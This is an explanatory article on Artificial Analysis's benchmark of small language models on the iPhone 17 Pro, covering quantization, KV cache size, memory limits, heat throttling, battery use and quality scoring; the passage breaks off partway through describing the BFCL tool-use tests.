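# The Artificial Analysis benchmark of small AI models on the iPhone 17 Pro

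## What was tested, and how a phone runs a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Most people use models that run in data centers, but developers also release models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which a recent phone can run by itself. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. On 24 August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings, launched a benchmark of models this small. Its announcement, *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), gives results for one phone, Apple's iPhone 17 Pro.

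Artificial Analysis tested 41 builds, each a downloadable version of a model with its weights stored at a stated precision. The five tests cover tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics, and a build's score is the unweighted average of its results, on a scale of 0 to 100. Liquid AI, Artificial Analysis's partner, measured how fast the builds run on the phone and how much memory they need; 33 of the 41 ran successfully on it. Liquid AI wrote the measuring software, Pipette, and released it as open source. It also develops the LFM series of models, several of which are in the ranking.

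Two models tied for first place with an average score of 63: Nanbeige4.2-3B, from a lab at the company Boss Zhipin, and Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B. When Artificial Analysis allowed each answer only as many tokens as the phone can write in one minute, the order changed, and a different Liquid AI model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, came first. (The live results page, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, now opens on the iPhone 18 Pro, so anyone who wants the launch figures needs the August article.)

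### Why small models got a benchmark of their own

Developers design most well-known AI tests to separate the largest models from each other, and small models all score near the bottom. Artificial Analysis gives GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench v2.1 as examples. Both use long, multi-step tasks that small models rarely finish, so their scores are near zero, and a difference such as 1% versus 2% is of almost no use to a buyer comparing phone models.

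The software can also affect the results. A program on the phone has to put the conversation in the exact text format that the model saw in training, then extract any tool calls from the model's reply. Artificial Analysis lists formats that leave out tool calls, parsers that drop a call when the model makes several at once, and server settings that silently divide the context window. With a 16K window and four parallel requests, for example, each request may get only 4K, and the model then appears unable to finish its answers. Heat, power mode and the way each operating system counts memory also change the results.

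The same model name can refer to many different files. Qwen3.5 9B, one of the largest models in the benchmark, has many versions on Hugging Face, the site where developers share model files. One common format, Q4_K_M, uses roughly 4 bits per weight. The company Unsloth's Q4_K_M build takes 5.68 GB, according to Tin Nguyen Lab's *Qwen3.5-9B-GGUF (Q4_K_M)*, which mirrors the file. *Qwen3.5 9B BitClass GGUF* lists a Q4_K_M build by another uploader, bartowski, at 6.17 GB. TheStageAI's *Qwen3.5 9B* offers four more builds, from 3.21 to 9.53 GB. These files differ in memory use, speed and possibly quality.

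Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* points out that developers usually report quality for the original full-precision weights on server hardware, while the phone loads a compressed version. Published scores therefore rarely show how well a model performs on a phone. The August benchmark uses the same build for its quality and speed tests, which is probably its most useful design decision.

### From prompt to answer

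Before a language model on a phone can answer a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The benchmark's standard request has a prompt of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, and an answer of exactly 256 tokens. The phone handles the request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt tokens together. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

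*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the chips that run such models, describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound. In prefill, the processor uses each piece of the weights it fetches from memory on hundreds of prompt tokens before it needs the next piece, so arithmetic is the slow part. In decode, it has to fetch all the weights again for every token, so memory limits the speed. The weights can't stay in the cache close to the processor because they take up at least hundreds of megabytes, and the iPhone 17 Pro's A19 Pro chip has 32 MB of shared cache.

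Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, put this into two formulas. For one token,

memory time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × number of parameters ÷ operations per second

and whichever is longer sets the pace. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. Notebookcheck's *Apple A19 Pro* gives up to 75.8 GB/s for the iPhone 17 Pro. The memory's own rating gives slightly more: 9,600 million transfers a second at 8 bytes each come to 76.8 GB/s. Either number will do for an estimate.

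Take a 9-billion-parameter model whose weights fill 5.6 GB. Reading them once at 76.8 GB/s takes 73 milliseconds, so the phone can write at most about 14 tokens a second, however good its processor is. The arithmetic for that token is 18 billion operations. The phone's graphics processor has a peak of about 2.5 trillion a second at 32-bit precision, so it needs about 7 milliseconds and spends the rest of the time waiting. For a 1,024-token prompt the balance tips the other way: the arithmetic grows to 18 trillion operations, about 7 seconds at the same rate, while the phone still has to read the weights only once or a few times. (The 7 seconds is crude, since the chip also has special matrix units that this rate leaves out.)

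Apple's comparison of two MacBook Pros supports the theory. One had the M4 chip and the other had the newer M5, which adds matrix units and has 28% more memory bandwidth. Running a 4-bit build of Qwen3-8B, the M5 produced the first token 3.97 times faster. Nearly all of that time is prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and the better arithmetic hardware sped it up. The M5 generated later tokens only 1.24 times faster, slightly less than the gain in bandwidth, so the better arithmetic hardware did next to nothing for this stage.

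Real decode speeds stay somewhat below the limit set by memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of a 7-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's L4, a data-center chip. The bandwidth allowed one token every 51 milliseconds and the chip took 62, so it reached 82% of the possible speed. A phone may reach a different percentage, but the result suggests that dividing bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives a usable first estimate.

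The guess is much too high for one of the two winners, Nanbeige4.2-3B. Its 4-bit weights take about 2.4 GB, according to *Nanbeige 4.2 3B*, a repackaged copy on Hugging Face. That should allow 32 tokens a second, but the iPhone generates only 14. The reason is the model's "looped" design, described in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (Nanbeige LLM Lab, 2026), which passes every token through the same stack of 22 layers twice. The second pass doesn't add to the download, but the phone has to read the layers from memory again. It therefore reads between 4 and 5 GB per token, which limits it to perhaps 15 to 19 tokens a second, slightly above the measured 14.

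This also explains most of the difference between the tied models on the standard request, which takes LFM2.5-2.6B 8.0 seconds and Nanbeige4.2-3B 21.4. At 14 tokens a second, Nanbeige4.2-3B spends about 18 of those seconds generating the 256-token answer. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of models running on phones, also found that decode takes up most of the total time, especially for the larger models.

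### Quantization

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each, so a model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 GB. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB of memory in total, so that version can't load. Quantization makes the model smaller by storing the weights with fewer bits.

Most builds in the benchmark use Q4_K_M, a format from llama.cpp, the open-source program that runs all the tested models. The format divides the weights into small blocks, stores most weights as 4-bit numbers, and adds a few scaling factors per block, which the program uses to rebuild approximate values. The scaling factors take up space, and some parts of the model stay at a higher precision, so the average is more than 4 bits per weight. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight, according to the table that comes with llama.cpp's *quantize*, the tool that makes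 these files.

In *Qwen3.5 9B GGUF Quant Lab*, the Hugging Face user steven0226 measured how compression affects quality by making a series of builds of the same 9-billion-parameter model and testing each. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a sample text, so lower is better. The exam is a fixed set of 500 questions from TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese. The last column is 76.8 GB/s divided by the file size.

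| Format | Size | English perplexity | Exam score | Most tokens per second the iPhone's bandwidth allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (16 bits) | 17.9 GB | 8.01 | 68.8% | does not fit |
| Q8_0 | 9.5 GB | 8.02 | 69.2% | 8 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.6 GB | 8.11 | 68.4% | 14 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.6 GB | 9.04 | 63.0% | 17 |
| Q2_K | 3.8 GB | 100.87 | 28.6% | 20 |

(The true limits are a bit higher, because the phone looks up only one row of the model's input table for each token and skips the rest.)

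Going from 16 bits to Q4_K_M shrinks the file to less than a third of its size and raises English perplexity by about 1%. The model also answers two fewer exam questions correctly out of 500, a difference small enough to be noise. Below Q4_K_M, quality falls quickly, and the Q2_K build scores close to guessing. Q4_K_M therefore looks like a sensible choice for a phone, at least for this model. However, steven0226 tested with reasoning switched off, so the results don't measure whether small errors accumulate when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Liquid AI also warns that the loss varies with the model, the format and the task.

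Almost all of the speedup is in decode. In llama.cpp's table, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model goes from 29 to 72 tokens a second when its weights go from 16 bits to Q4_K_M. Prefill gets about 11% slower, because smaller weights don't reduce the arithmetic and the program has to unpack them first. Bi and colleagues similarly found, on an Apple M1 Pro and other machines, that Q4_K_M helped a great deal with short prompts and long answers but much less with long prompts and short answers.

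Speed depends on the program as well as the format. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports that on the L4 chip, one program ran a roughly 4-bit model 3.59 times as fast as the 16-bit original, while the speedup with another program was only 1.38 times. A smaller file only helps much if the software reads it efficiently. The August results are for llama.cpp only.

### The KV cache

Weights are not the only thing in memory. To write the next token, a standard model compares it with every earlier token in the context, and for that it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token, a key and a value. Recomputing them at each step would be very slow, so the phone stores them in the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache with entries for the prompt, and decode adds one more entry for each token it writes. For a standard model the size is

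2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Layers are the processing steps a token goes through in order. A KV head is one of several sets of keys and values that a layer keeps, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key contains.

A hypothetical model with 36 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per value adds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes to its cache for each token. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, gives the same dimensions for Qwen3 8B. The cache takes 1.2 GB at 8K tokens (8,192), 2.4 GB at 16K and 9.7 GB at 64K. At Q4_K_M the weights take about 5 GB, so the model needs roughly 6 GB in total at 8K tokens and nearly 15 GB at 64K, which is more than the phone has. This is why Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* counts the cache at 8K tokens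 in its entry rule, which admits only models that fit in 8 GB.

Many recent small models are designed to need far less memory for keys and values. Some let several layers share one set. Others, such as Qwen3.5, replace most of the standard layers with kinds that use a fixed amount of memory regardless of the text's length, so only the remaining full-attention layers add to the cache. Raschka calculates that Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, adds 18 KiB per token, an eighth of the invented model's 144 KiB. Nanbeige4.2-3B instead keeps a separate cache for each of the two passes of its loop. Nanbeige LLM Lab tried sharing one cache between them, which would have halved the memory needed, but the model performed worse.

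Because of these differences, whether a 64K window fits in phone memory depends on the model. Artificial Analysis writes in its launch article that it does not fit. That is true of the invented model and others like it, but too strong as a general statement, since the formula gives only 1.2 GB of cache for Gemma 4 E2B at 64K. The time it takes to fill such long contexts is a better argument against using them on a phone.

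A long context also slows decode, because the phone has to read the cache as well as the weights for every new token. Liquid AI measured two 350-million-parameter models from IBM's Granite series on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra. When the prompt grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the standard model kept 34% of its decode speed, while the hybrid model, which has few standard attention layers, kept 78%.

### Reasoning variants

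Some models can write out their working before they answer, usually as a mode of the same model. In Unsloth's instructions for Qwen3.5, thinking is a setting on the same download and is off by default. Nanbeige LLM Lab likewise trained one model to respond in both ways. Artificial Analysis tests and lists the two modes as separate variants, though it doesn't yet cover both for every model. Both modes use the same weights and take the same time per token at a given context length, but thinking produces more tokens. Working often raises scores in mathematics and science, but each token of it requires a full decode step and adds an entry to the KV cache. The user may barely notice the delay on a data-center chip, but on the iPhone, Nanbeige4.2-3B would need well over two minutes to write 2,000 tokens of working before starting its answer. The standard request doesn't capture this delay because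 its answer is always 256 tokens long.

### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The name LFM2.5-8B-A1B refers to about 8 billion parameters in total and about 1 billion active for each token. Liquid AI lists the exact figures as 8.5 billion and 1.5 billion.

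The phone reads only 1.5 billion of LFM2.5-8B-A1B's 8.5 billion parameters for each token, which suits decode well. At 4.89 bits per weight, that is about 0.9 GB per token, so the iPhone's bandwidth would allow up to about 80 tokens a second. If the phone had to read all 8.5 billion, the limit would be about 15. The measured times are consistent with these estimates. LFM2.5-8B-A1B finishes the standard request in 5.7 seconds, while the two dense 9-billion-parameter models in the ranking take more than 25.

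A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory because the next token may need any of them, as Patel and Singh note. On the Galaxy S26 Ultra, Liquid AI measured a peak of 5.7 GB for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, about what one would expect from a dense model of the same total size. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that the 16-bit version of this model did not fit in memory on a Mac with an M2 Pro chip, even though it would have read only about 3 GB per token. The model wrote 79 tokens a second when quantized to 8 bits and 129 at 4 bits. Someone choosing a model for a phone therefore has to check the total parameter count to see whether the model will load, and the active count to estimate how fast it will write.

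## Measuring memory and speed on the phone

### The 8 GB entry rule

A model can enter the benchmark if its quantized weights and the KV cache for 8K tokens together fit in 8 GB. Artificial Analysis considers 8K tokens generous for everyday phone tasks, including the instructions and tool descriptions that an app adds to the prompt. Q4_K_M averages about 4.89 bits per weight, so about 13 billion parameters would fill the 8 GB and leave no room for the cache. If the cache takes 1.2 GB, as in the earlier example with 36 layers, the limit is about 11 billion parameters.

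The rule is the same for every phone, so a model can qualify and still not run on a particular one. Eight of the 41 builds did not run on the iPhone 17 Pro. On its live results page, Artificial Analysis marks all such builds with the same note, which says that the model did not fit or exceeded the time limit. A missing result therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model was too large.

An iPhone also gives a single app much less than its full memory, and iOS shuts down any app that goes over its limit. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) estimates that limit at about 6 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro, even for an app with Apple's permission to use more memory than usual. The researchers trained two language models on longer and longer texts until iOS stopped them, and the largest run that iOS didn't stop used 5.7 GB. A developer's post on Apple's forum,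 *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, reports a limit of 6,144 MB on both a 12 GB iPhone 17 Pro Max and an 8 GB iPhone 16 Pro Max. The developer was running a Gemma 4 model that used 4.4 GB once loaded, and a test with images, video and audio finished only after the developer cut one graphics buffer from 512 MB to 64 MB.

This seems to conflict with the benchmark, where the models that used the most memory peaked at 6.9 GB on the same kind of phone. One possible explanation is that llama.cpp maps the weights file into memory instead of copying it. Liquid AI tells app developers that iOS is far more lenient with mapped files. Another possibility is a debugging permission that raised the limit to 6,656 MB in the forum post, which would be just about enough. The published iPhone timings come from a version of Pipette that runs only on registered development devices and could therefore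 have that permission. Both explanations are guesses, so developers shouldn't yet assume that an ordinary App Store app can load a 9-billion-parameter model just because the benchmark app could.

Some evidence also suggests a memory limit for llama.cpp itself. In another forum post, *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone (LLM load fails)*, a developer reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model with 7.32 GB of weights failed to load on an iPhone Air, which also has 12 GB of memory, while models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran. The practical limit on these phones is probably around 7 GB, so the 8 GB rule allows some models that a 12 GB iPhone can't load.

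### How Liquid AI measures peak memory

In Liquid AI's *Peak Memory*, Pipette loads the model, has it process a fixed-length prompt and write one token, and records the highest memory use. The test includes writing a token because llama.cpp reserves some memory only when it starts writing. On Apple's chips, the main processor and the graphics processor share memory, so one number covers both.

Each build gets one such run. A second run in the same app would start with memory still reserved from the first, and the counter would still hold the old maximum, so the two readings wouldn't be independent. The memory figures therefore have no standard deviation. Pipette also skips the check that the phone is cool, because heat affects a model's speed but not how much memory it needs.

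On most other platforms, Pipette first runs the same workload in a separate process and discards the reading, which keeps the one-time compilation of graphics code out of the result. It does no such warm-up on the iPhone, according to Liquid AI's *Performance Methodology*, so the iPhone figures may be slightly high.

With a 4K prompt on the iPhone 17 Pro, the smallest models peak at 0.4 GB of memory, while Qwen3.5 9B and Ornith-1.0-9B both reach 6.9 GB. LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B, which tied for first place, need 2.3 GB and 4.0 GB respectively. Artificial Analysis warns that the heaviest models leave limited room for iOS and other apps on a 12 GB phone.

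Peak memory use is well above the download size. Nanbeige4.2-3B's weights take about 2.4 GB, and running the model takes another 1.6 GB. Qwen3.5 9B needs roughly 1.2 GB on top of its weights. The KV cache accounts for some of this extra memory, and working buffers presumably account for most of the rest. Estimating memory use from file size means adding at least a gigabyte for models like these.

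### Four different context lengths

Each step of the benchmark uses its own context length. The table shows the resulting KV cache sizes for the hypothetical 36-layer model from the previous section, which adds 144 KiB per token, and for Gemma 4 E2B, which adds 18 KiB.

| Step | Tokens in the context | Cache of the 36-layer model | Cache of Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a request | 1,280 | 0.2 GB | 0.02 GB |
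| Measuring peak memory | 4K | 0.6 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Applying the entry rule | 8K | 1.2 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Scoring quality | up to 16K | 2.4 GB | 0.3 GB |

The published memory figure therefore understates the memory a phone needs to produce answers as long as those used for the quality score. For Gemma 4 E2B the difference is about 0.2 GB, which hardly matters. The 36-layer model would need 1.8 GB more at 16K than at 4K. Its weights already take about 5 GB, so it would go well past the 6 GB figure from Geyko and the forum post.

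Nanbeige4.2-3B could have the same problem, because it keeps a separate cache for each pass through its layers. If half of the 1.6 GB it needs on top of its weights is cache, that half would grow from 0.8 GB at 4K to 3.2 GB at 16K, and the model would need 6.4 GB in total. The true share could be smaller or larger, but a peak of 4.0 GB at 4K does not guarantee that the model can use its full 16K on the phone.

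The August ranking never required the phone to hold 16K tokens, because Artificial Analysis treats the quality scores as independent of the device and the longest prompt in Pipette's standard set is 8,192 tokens. The 4K figure is still the right one for short conversations, though Artificial Analysis notes that context limits on real phones are often below 4K. The mismatch matters mainly to people who choose a reasoning model for its 16K score and expect it to reason at that length on their phone.

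### Sparse models save time but not memory

A mixture-of-experts model can generate text faster than smaller dense models. In Liquid AI's tests of its own LFM2.5-8B-A1B on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, the model was 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3.5-4B and 2.6 times as fast as Ministral 3 3B after a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Both are dense models with fewer than half as many parameters. LFM2.5-8B-A1B still needed 5.7 GB (5.29 GiB) of memory.

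At the usual Q4_K_M average, the weights of a dense 4-billion-parameter model take about 2.4 GB, and those of LFM2.5-8B-A1B about 5.2 GB. Switching from Qwen3.5-4B to LFM2.5-8B-A1B makes answers more than twice as fast but needs more than twice as much memory for the weights. That may be a good trade on an otherwise idle phone, but it's a worse one for an app that has to share about 6 GB between the model, a long conversation and perhaps some photos.

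The exact peak memory use on an iPhone may differ from the Samsung figure because Liquid AI runs models on the Samsung phone's main processor and the iPhone's graphics processor, and its counters don't cover the same things on both. But the weights, which make up most of the total, are the same size on either phone.

### What 1-bit weights allow

Quantization can greatly reduce the memory a model needs. The company PrismML made Bonsai 27B by quantizing Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which takes about 54 GB at 16 bits. A good 4-bit build of the original takes 18 GB, still far too much for any phone. The smallest version of Bonsai takes 3.9 GB, according to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*.

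In that version, every weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. PrismML gives an average of 1.125 bits per weight, which matches 128 weights sharing one 16-bit scale (1 + 16/128). At that rate, 27 billion weights take 3.8 GB. A second version, which PrismML intends for laptops, also allows 0, which raises the average to 1.71 bits and the size to 5.9 GB.

Such heavy compression reduces quality somewhat. In PrismML's own tests on 15 benchmarks, the average fell from 85.0 for the original to 76.1 for the 1-bit version. Mathematics fell only from 95.3 to 91.7, but tool use fell from 80.0 to 66.0 and instruction following from 78.4 to 65.8. PrismML writes that tool calling stays within a few points of full precision, but its table shows a 14-point drop. Tool use and instruction following are two of the five abilities that Artificial Analysis tests, so these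 losses are a drawback for a phone model.

Even so, ordinary methods appear to do worse at this size. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, which summarizes PrismML's white paper, reports that a conventional build of the same original model takes 9.4 GB and scores only 72.7. This is again a vendor's comparison, but it agrees with steven0226's tests of Qwen3.5 9B, where an ordinary 2-bit build scored close to guessing.

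A 27-billion-parameter model can thus take up less memory than a 9-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M, whose weights alone need 5.6 GB. Comparing all models at about the same precision is therefore hard to defend. With 4 GB for weights, a developer could choose a 27-billion-parameter model at about 1 bit, a 6.5-billion-parameter model at Q4_K_M, or a model with just under 4 billion parameters at 8 bits. The launch ranking can't show which of these is best, because it includes most models only at Q4_K_M. Artificial Analysis plans to compare models by memory footprint instead, so that heavily compressed large models can be compared fairly with lightly compressed small ones.

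That would be a better comparison, though memory isn't the only limit. The Decoder reports that PrismML measured about 11 tokens a second for the 1-bit version on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Reading 3.9 GB per token at the iPhone 17 Pro's 76.8 GB/s would allow almost 20, so something other than memory bandwidth probably slows it down. Using fewer bits per weight also doesn't shrink the KV cache, which has to fit in the memory the weights leave free. The speed of a Bonsai model depends partly on its software, too. Pipette runs these models on PrismML's modified copy of llama.cpp and most others on the standard one, according to Liquid AI's *Limitations and Future Directions*.

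### How Pipette times a request

The end-to-end times in the ranking come from one fixed procedure, which Liquid AI's *End-to-End Latency* describes. For the standard request it goes as follows:

1. Pipette builds a prompt of exactly 1,024 tokens. It adds text and counts the tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, until the number is right.
2. It runs the request once as a warm-up and discards the time.
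3. It waits until the phone is cool and idle.
4. It submits the prompt and measures the time until the last token of the answer arrives. The model has to write exactly 256 tokens, even if it would normally have stopped earlier.
5. It repeats the wait and the measurement until it has five times, and reports their mean and standard deviation.

According to Liquid AI, an iPhone currently counts as "cool and idle" when iOS reports a normal thermal state, the chip is below 36 °C, and running programs keep less than one processor core busy over a full second. If the phone doesn't meet all three conditions within five minutes, Pipette abandons the whole test and records an error. It doesn't keep a time from a hot phone or an average of fewer than five runs. Larger models heat the phone more, so they are more likely to have no result.

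The procedure removes several sources of variation. The model always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling can't change the output between runs. Pipette also checks the token counts of every request and discards the run if they are wrong. It turns off prompt caching, which would otherwise let the phone reuse its work from the previous run and skip most of the prefill.

Some of these choices make the test less like real use. In a chat, an app can normally keep the cache from earlier turns, so the reply to a follow-up question may start much sooner than the reply to the standard request. The fixed token counts also hide differences between models. A model whose tokenizer fits more words into each token processes more text in the same test, but its time doesn't reflect this. The time also doesn't show whether a model tends to answer in 50 tokens or 5,000, which can matter more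 to a user than its speed per token.

The standard deviation shows how much the five runs varied. If four runs take 8.0 seconds and one takes 9.0, the mean is 8.2 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.45. The mean alone doesn't show that one run was slow. Without the spread, differences of a few tenths of a second in the ranking may not mean much. Artificial Analysis' launch article gives only single numbers, so anyone who wants the spread has to look in Pipette's published records.

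Timing starts when the app submits the prompt, so it excludes downloading and installing the model, loading it into memory, the warm-up and the waits for the phone to cool. Of these, users will notice loading most, because the phone has to read several gigabytes of weights from storage before a large model can answer its first question. No speed figure in the ranking includes loading time, not even the end-to-end time.

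### Where Nanbeige4.2-3B's 21.4 seconds go

At the published speed of 14 tokens a second, Nanbeige4.2-3B takes about 18 of its 21.4 seconds to write the 256-token answer. That leaves about 3 seconds for the 1,024-token prompt, so the phone processes the prompt at roughly 330 tokens a second, more than 20 times as fast as it writes. This is an estimate, because the 14 is rounded and the two published figures come from separate tests. A true speed between 13.5 and 14.5 would leave between 2.4 and 3.7 seconds for the prompt. Pipette measures writing speed over 100 tokens, as Liquid AI's *Decode Throughput* explains, and the speed depends on how much text is already in the context.

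The split helps estimate how long other requests would take. With the same 1,024-token prompt and a 50-token answer, Nanbeige4.2-3B would take about 7 seconds. A 100-token prompt with a 500-token answer would take about 36 seconds, even though it has less than half as many tokens as the standard request. For this model, asking for a shorter answer saves far more time than shortening the prompt.

### What happens when the phone gets hot

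Each of Liquid AI's test phones has a powered cooler clamped to its back and stays on a charger. Liquid AI describes the results as lab-condition results and writes that a device with added cooling does not represent the product as sold.

The cooler doesn't prevent all slowdowns either. Pipette checks the temperature only before a run. On a Galaxy S26 Ultra with a cooler, the hottest part of the main processor reached its 105 °C limit within 2 to 4 seconds under full load. Liquid AI doesn't give a similar figure for the iPhone, but a 20-second run on it could also include some time at reduced speed.

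*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an iPhone 16 Pro, the 17 Pro's predecessor, slows down without a cooler. In a room at about 22 °C, the phone ran a 4-bit build of Qwen 2.5 1.5B in MLX, Apple's framework for running models, and generated the same 819-token essay 20 times with a one-second break after each. Its speed peaked at 40.5 tokens a second, averaged 25.0 from the third essay to the sixteenth, and settled at 23.7 for the last four, 41.5% below the peak.

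Most of the slowdown came early. The first two essays took about 45 seconds together, so the phone had been writing for less than a minute when its speed dropped. Reading the prompt also slowed down, from 0.27 seconds at best to 0.54 at worst. A benchmark that cools the phone before every short answer would report something close to the 40.5, while a person in a long conversation would mostly get about 25. (This was one phone, one small model and one prompt, so the exact percentages may not carry over.)

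The iPhone 17 Pro should do better, because Apple gave it a vapor chamber that spreads heat away from the chip. Two companies that sell on-device AI have tested the new phones. Argmax's *iPhone 17* (2025) describes transcribing 30 minutes of speech in real time on the phone's graphics processor, using a 0.6-billion-parameter speech recognizer, and calls the new cooling highly effective. It shows the result in a video but gives no figures for the slowdown. According to The Decoder, PrismML found that the chip in an iPhone 17 Pro Max throttled slightly after a little over five minutes of running Bonsai 27B. Both companies were testing their own products, but both results suggest that the new phones handle heat better.

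Geyko and colleagues got a worse result from a much heavier test on the 17 Pro, in which they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the phone for hours, without a case or a cooler. Throughput fell from 166 training tokens a second to between 83 and 89. Half of the drop came within about six minutes, and the speed leveled off after a little more than half an hour. Pausing between training steps didn't help, because the phone lost more time in the pauses than it gained from being cooler.

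Training keeps the arithmetic units busy almost all the time, so it is more like reading an endless prompt than writing an answer. It probably shows the worst case for a 17 Pro at room temperature. Geyko and colleagues think that ordinary requests seldom run into this problem, because each one ends within seconds and the phone cools before the next. That's plausible for occasional quick questions, but it doesn't hold for back-to-back answers, as the iPhone 16 Pro test shows, or for a reasoning model that writes for several minutes before answering.

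The phone recovers quickly. After an hour of training, Geyko and colleagues let it rest and ran a single training step every two minutes to check its speed. It regained half of its lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. Tummalapalli and colleagues rate the iPhone 16 Pro as suitable for 5 to 10 requests an hour but not for more than 20.

An app can't easily tell its user what speed to expect. The only heat signal Apple offers ordinary apps is a thermal state with four levels. Liquid AI found that the thermal state can still read normal after the chip has slowed down. In Geyko and colleagues' test, the speed recovered in six minutes, but the thermal state took 26 minutes to return to normal.

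If Nanbeige4.2-3B slowed down on a hot 17 Pro as much as the small Qwen model did on the 16 Pro, it would write about 8 tokens a second and take twice as long to read the prompt. The standard request would then take about 37 seconds instead of 21.4. This is a pessimistic guess because the 17 Pro has better cooling. Heat slows every model, so their order by speed is likely to change less than their times. The gaps between them may widen, though, because a slow model keeps the chip working longer for the same answer.

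### Battery use

Pipette doesn't publish energy measurements, and a battery reading from a phone on a charger wouldn't be useful anyway. In separate training runs by Geyko and colleagues, the iPhone 17 Pro drew about 4 watts more than when it was idle with the screen on. One run that started with a full battery lasted 3.6 hours before the phone shut down.

In a test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro lost 5% of its charge while writing 20 essays, which took about 11 minutes. They project about 400 such answers on a full battery. But Geyko and colleagues found that their iPhone reported its battery level to apps almost entirely in steps of 5%. If the 16 Pro does the same, the measured loss was a single step, and the true drain could have been much smaller or nearly twice as large, which would make the projection unreliable.

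PrismML's test of Bonsai 27B generated 672 tokens for each percent of charge, The Decoder reports. At 11 tokens a second, that is about 1% a minute, so a full battery would last an hour and 40 minutes. The phone in this vendor test, a Pro Max, drained more than twice as fast as Geyko and colleagues' smaller phone. Heat may explain the difference, because a phone that has throttled for hours draws less power than one still running at full speed. If so, 4 watts is probably too low for short requests.

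These two rates give a rough range for how much battery the models in the benchmark would use. At 4 watts, Nanbeige4.2-3B would use 86 joules on the standard request, or 0.15% of the iPhone 17 Pro's 55.6-kilojoule battery. At PrismML's rate of 1% a minute, it would use 0.36%. LFM2.5-2.6B would use only 0.06% to 0.13%, because it finishes in 8.0 seconds. Either model could answer hundreds of such requests on one charge.

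Long reasoning uses more battery. In the earlier example, where Nanbeige4.2-3B writes 2,000 tokens of working, the phone would use 1% to 2.4% of its battery before the answer starts. The user also has to keep the app on screen the whole time, because the benchmark's iPhone version of llama.cpp runs on the graphics processor. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, iOS cut off an ordinary background task's access to that processor within seconds after the app left the screen.

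## Scoring the quality of the answers

Artificial Analysis ran each build through the five tests on its own systems, not on the iPhone, again using llama.cpp. It then listed the scores next to the speed and memory figures that Liquid AI had measured on the phone. Artificial Analysis calls the scores "device-agnostic", though some press coverage of the launch implied that they came from tests on the phone.

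This is why 41 builds have a score and only 33 have an iPhone time, and why a build keeps the same score on every phone, however slow or hot the phone is. A phone should give nearly the same answers as the test machine, since it loads the same file in the same program, but different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can occasionally change a token. The conditions differ more, because a model in the tests can take as long as it needs and use up to 16K tokens of context. An attempt that reaches the context limit before the final answer counts as wrong.

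Artificial Analysis asks each model every question five times, except in the largest test, AA-Omniscience, which it runs once. It averages the results, so a problem that the model solves three times out of five counts as 60%. This makes at least 14,160 answers for each model variant. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of chance in a model's answers, but not in the choice of questions, and some of the question sets are small. If the questions are treated as a random sample of similar ones, a leading model's average score has a standard error of roughly one point, and the top four models are within two points of each other.

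### Tool use: BFCL

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can use tools. A tool is a function that an app makes available to the model, such as one that sets an alarm. The model calls it by writing its name and the required values in a fixed format. Artificial Analysis uses 640 tasks in three categories, which count equally toward the BFCL score.

In 200 tasks, the model must choose the right function from several and fill in the correct values. Another 200 tasks take several turns. In one, from a copy of the tasks on Hugging Face, the user asks the model to move a report into a new folder, search the report for "budget analysis", sort its lines and compare it with the previous report. The expected answer to the first request is three function calls: open the folder, create the new one and move the file.

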